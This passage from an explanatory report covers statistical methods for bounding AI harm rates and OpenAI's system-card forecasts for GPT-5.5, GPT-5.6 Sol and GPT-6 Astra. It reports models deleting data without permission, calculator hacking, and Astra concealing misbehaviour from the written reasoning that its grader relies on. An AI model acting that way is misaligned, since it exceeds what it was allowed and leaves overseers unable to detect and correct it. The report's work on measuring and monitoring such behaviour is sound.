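harmless replies in a row. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, that is about 460. For 1 in 10 million, it is 46 million.

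A targeted attack can provide stronger evidence with far fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of an attack that produces harm 90% of the time if a model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. One failure of that attack is as informative as roughly 4,400 harmless replies to ordinary test prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping targeted tests for rare, severe harms.

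### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but reported few checks against later outcomes. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". By July, the company had changed its software so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates of misbehaviour.

In the July card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that the model would produce about as much harmful content overall as GPT-5.5, but that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI measured the environment's error before release by having GPT-5.5 replay its own earlier conversations. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar misbehaviour. The simulation showed no calculator hacking, but this is weak evidence given the earlier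 21-fold underestimate, unless the repairs to the environment fixed that problem.

OpenAI could check one forecast in the same card. The simulation of employee coding tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored real use inside the company, it found an increase of similar size.

In September, the GPT-6 Astra card forecast that the model would take 53% fewer of these serious actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, with 34 flagged tasks against 73. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. This interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the simulated tools or the grader. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, which the grader relies on. Some of the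 apparent reduction could therefore be misbehaviour the grader no longer detects, and the same grader would also miss it after release. The forecast covers only coding work inside OpenAI, and the card's safety and alignment chapters contain no equivalent for ChatGPT.
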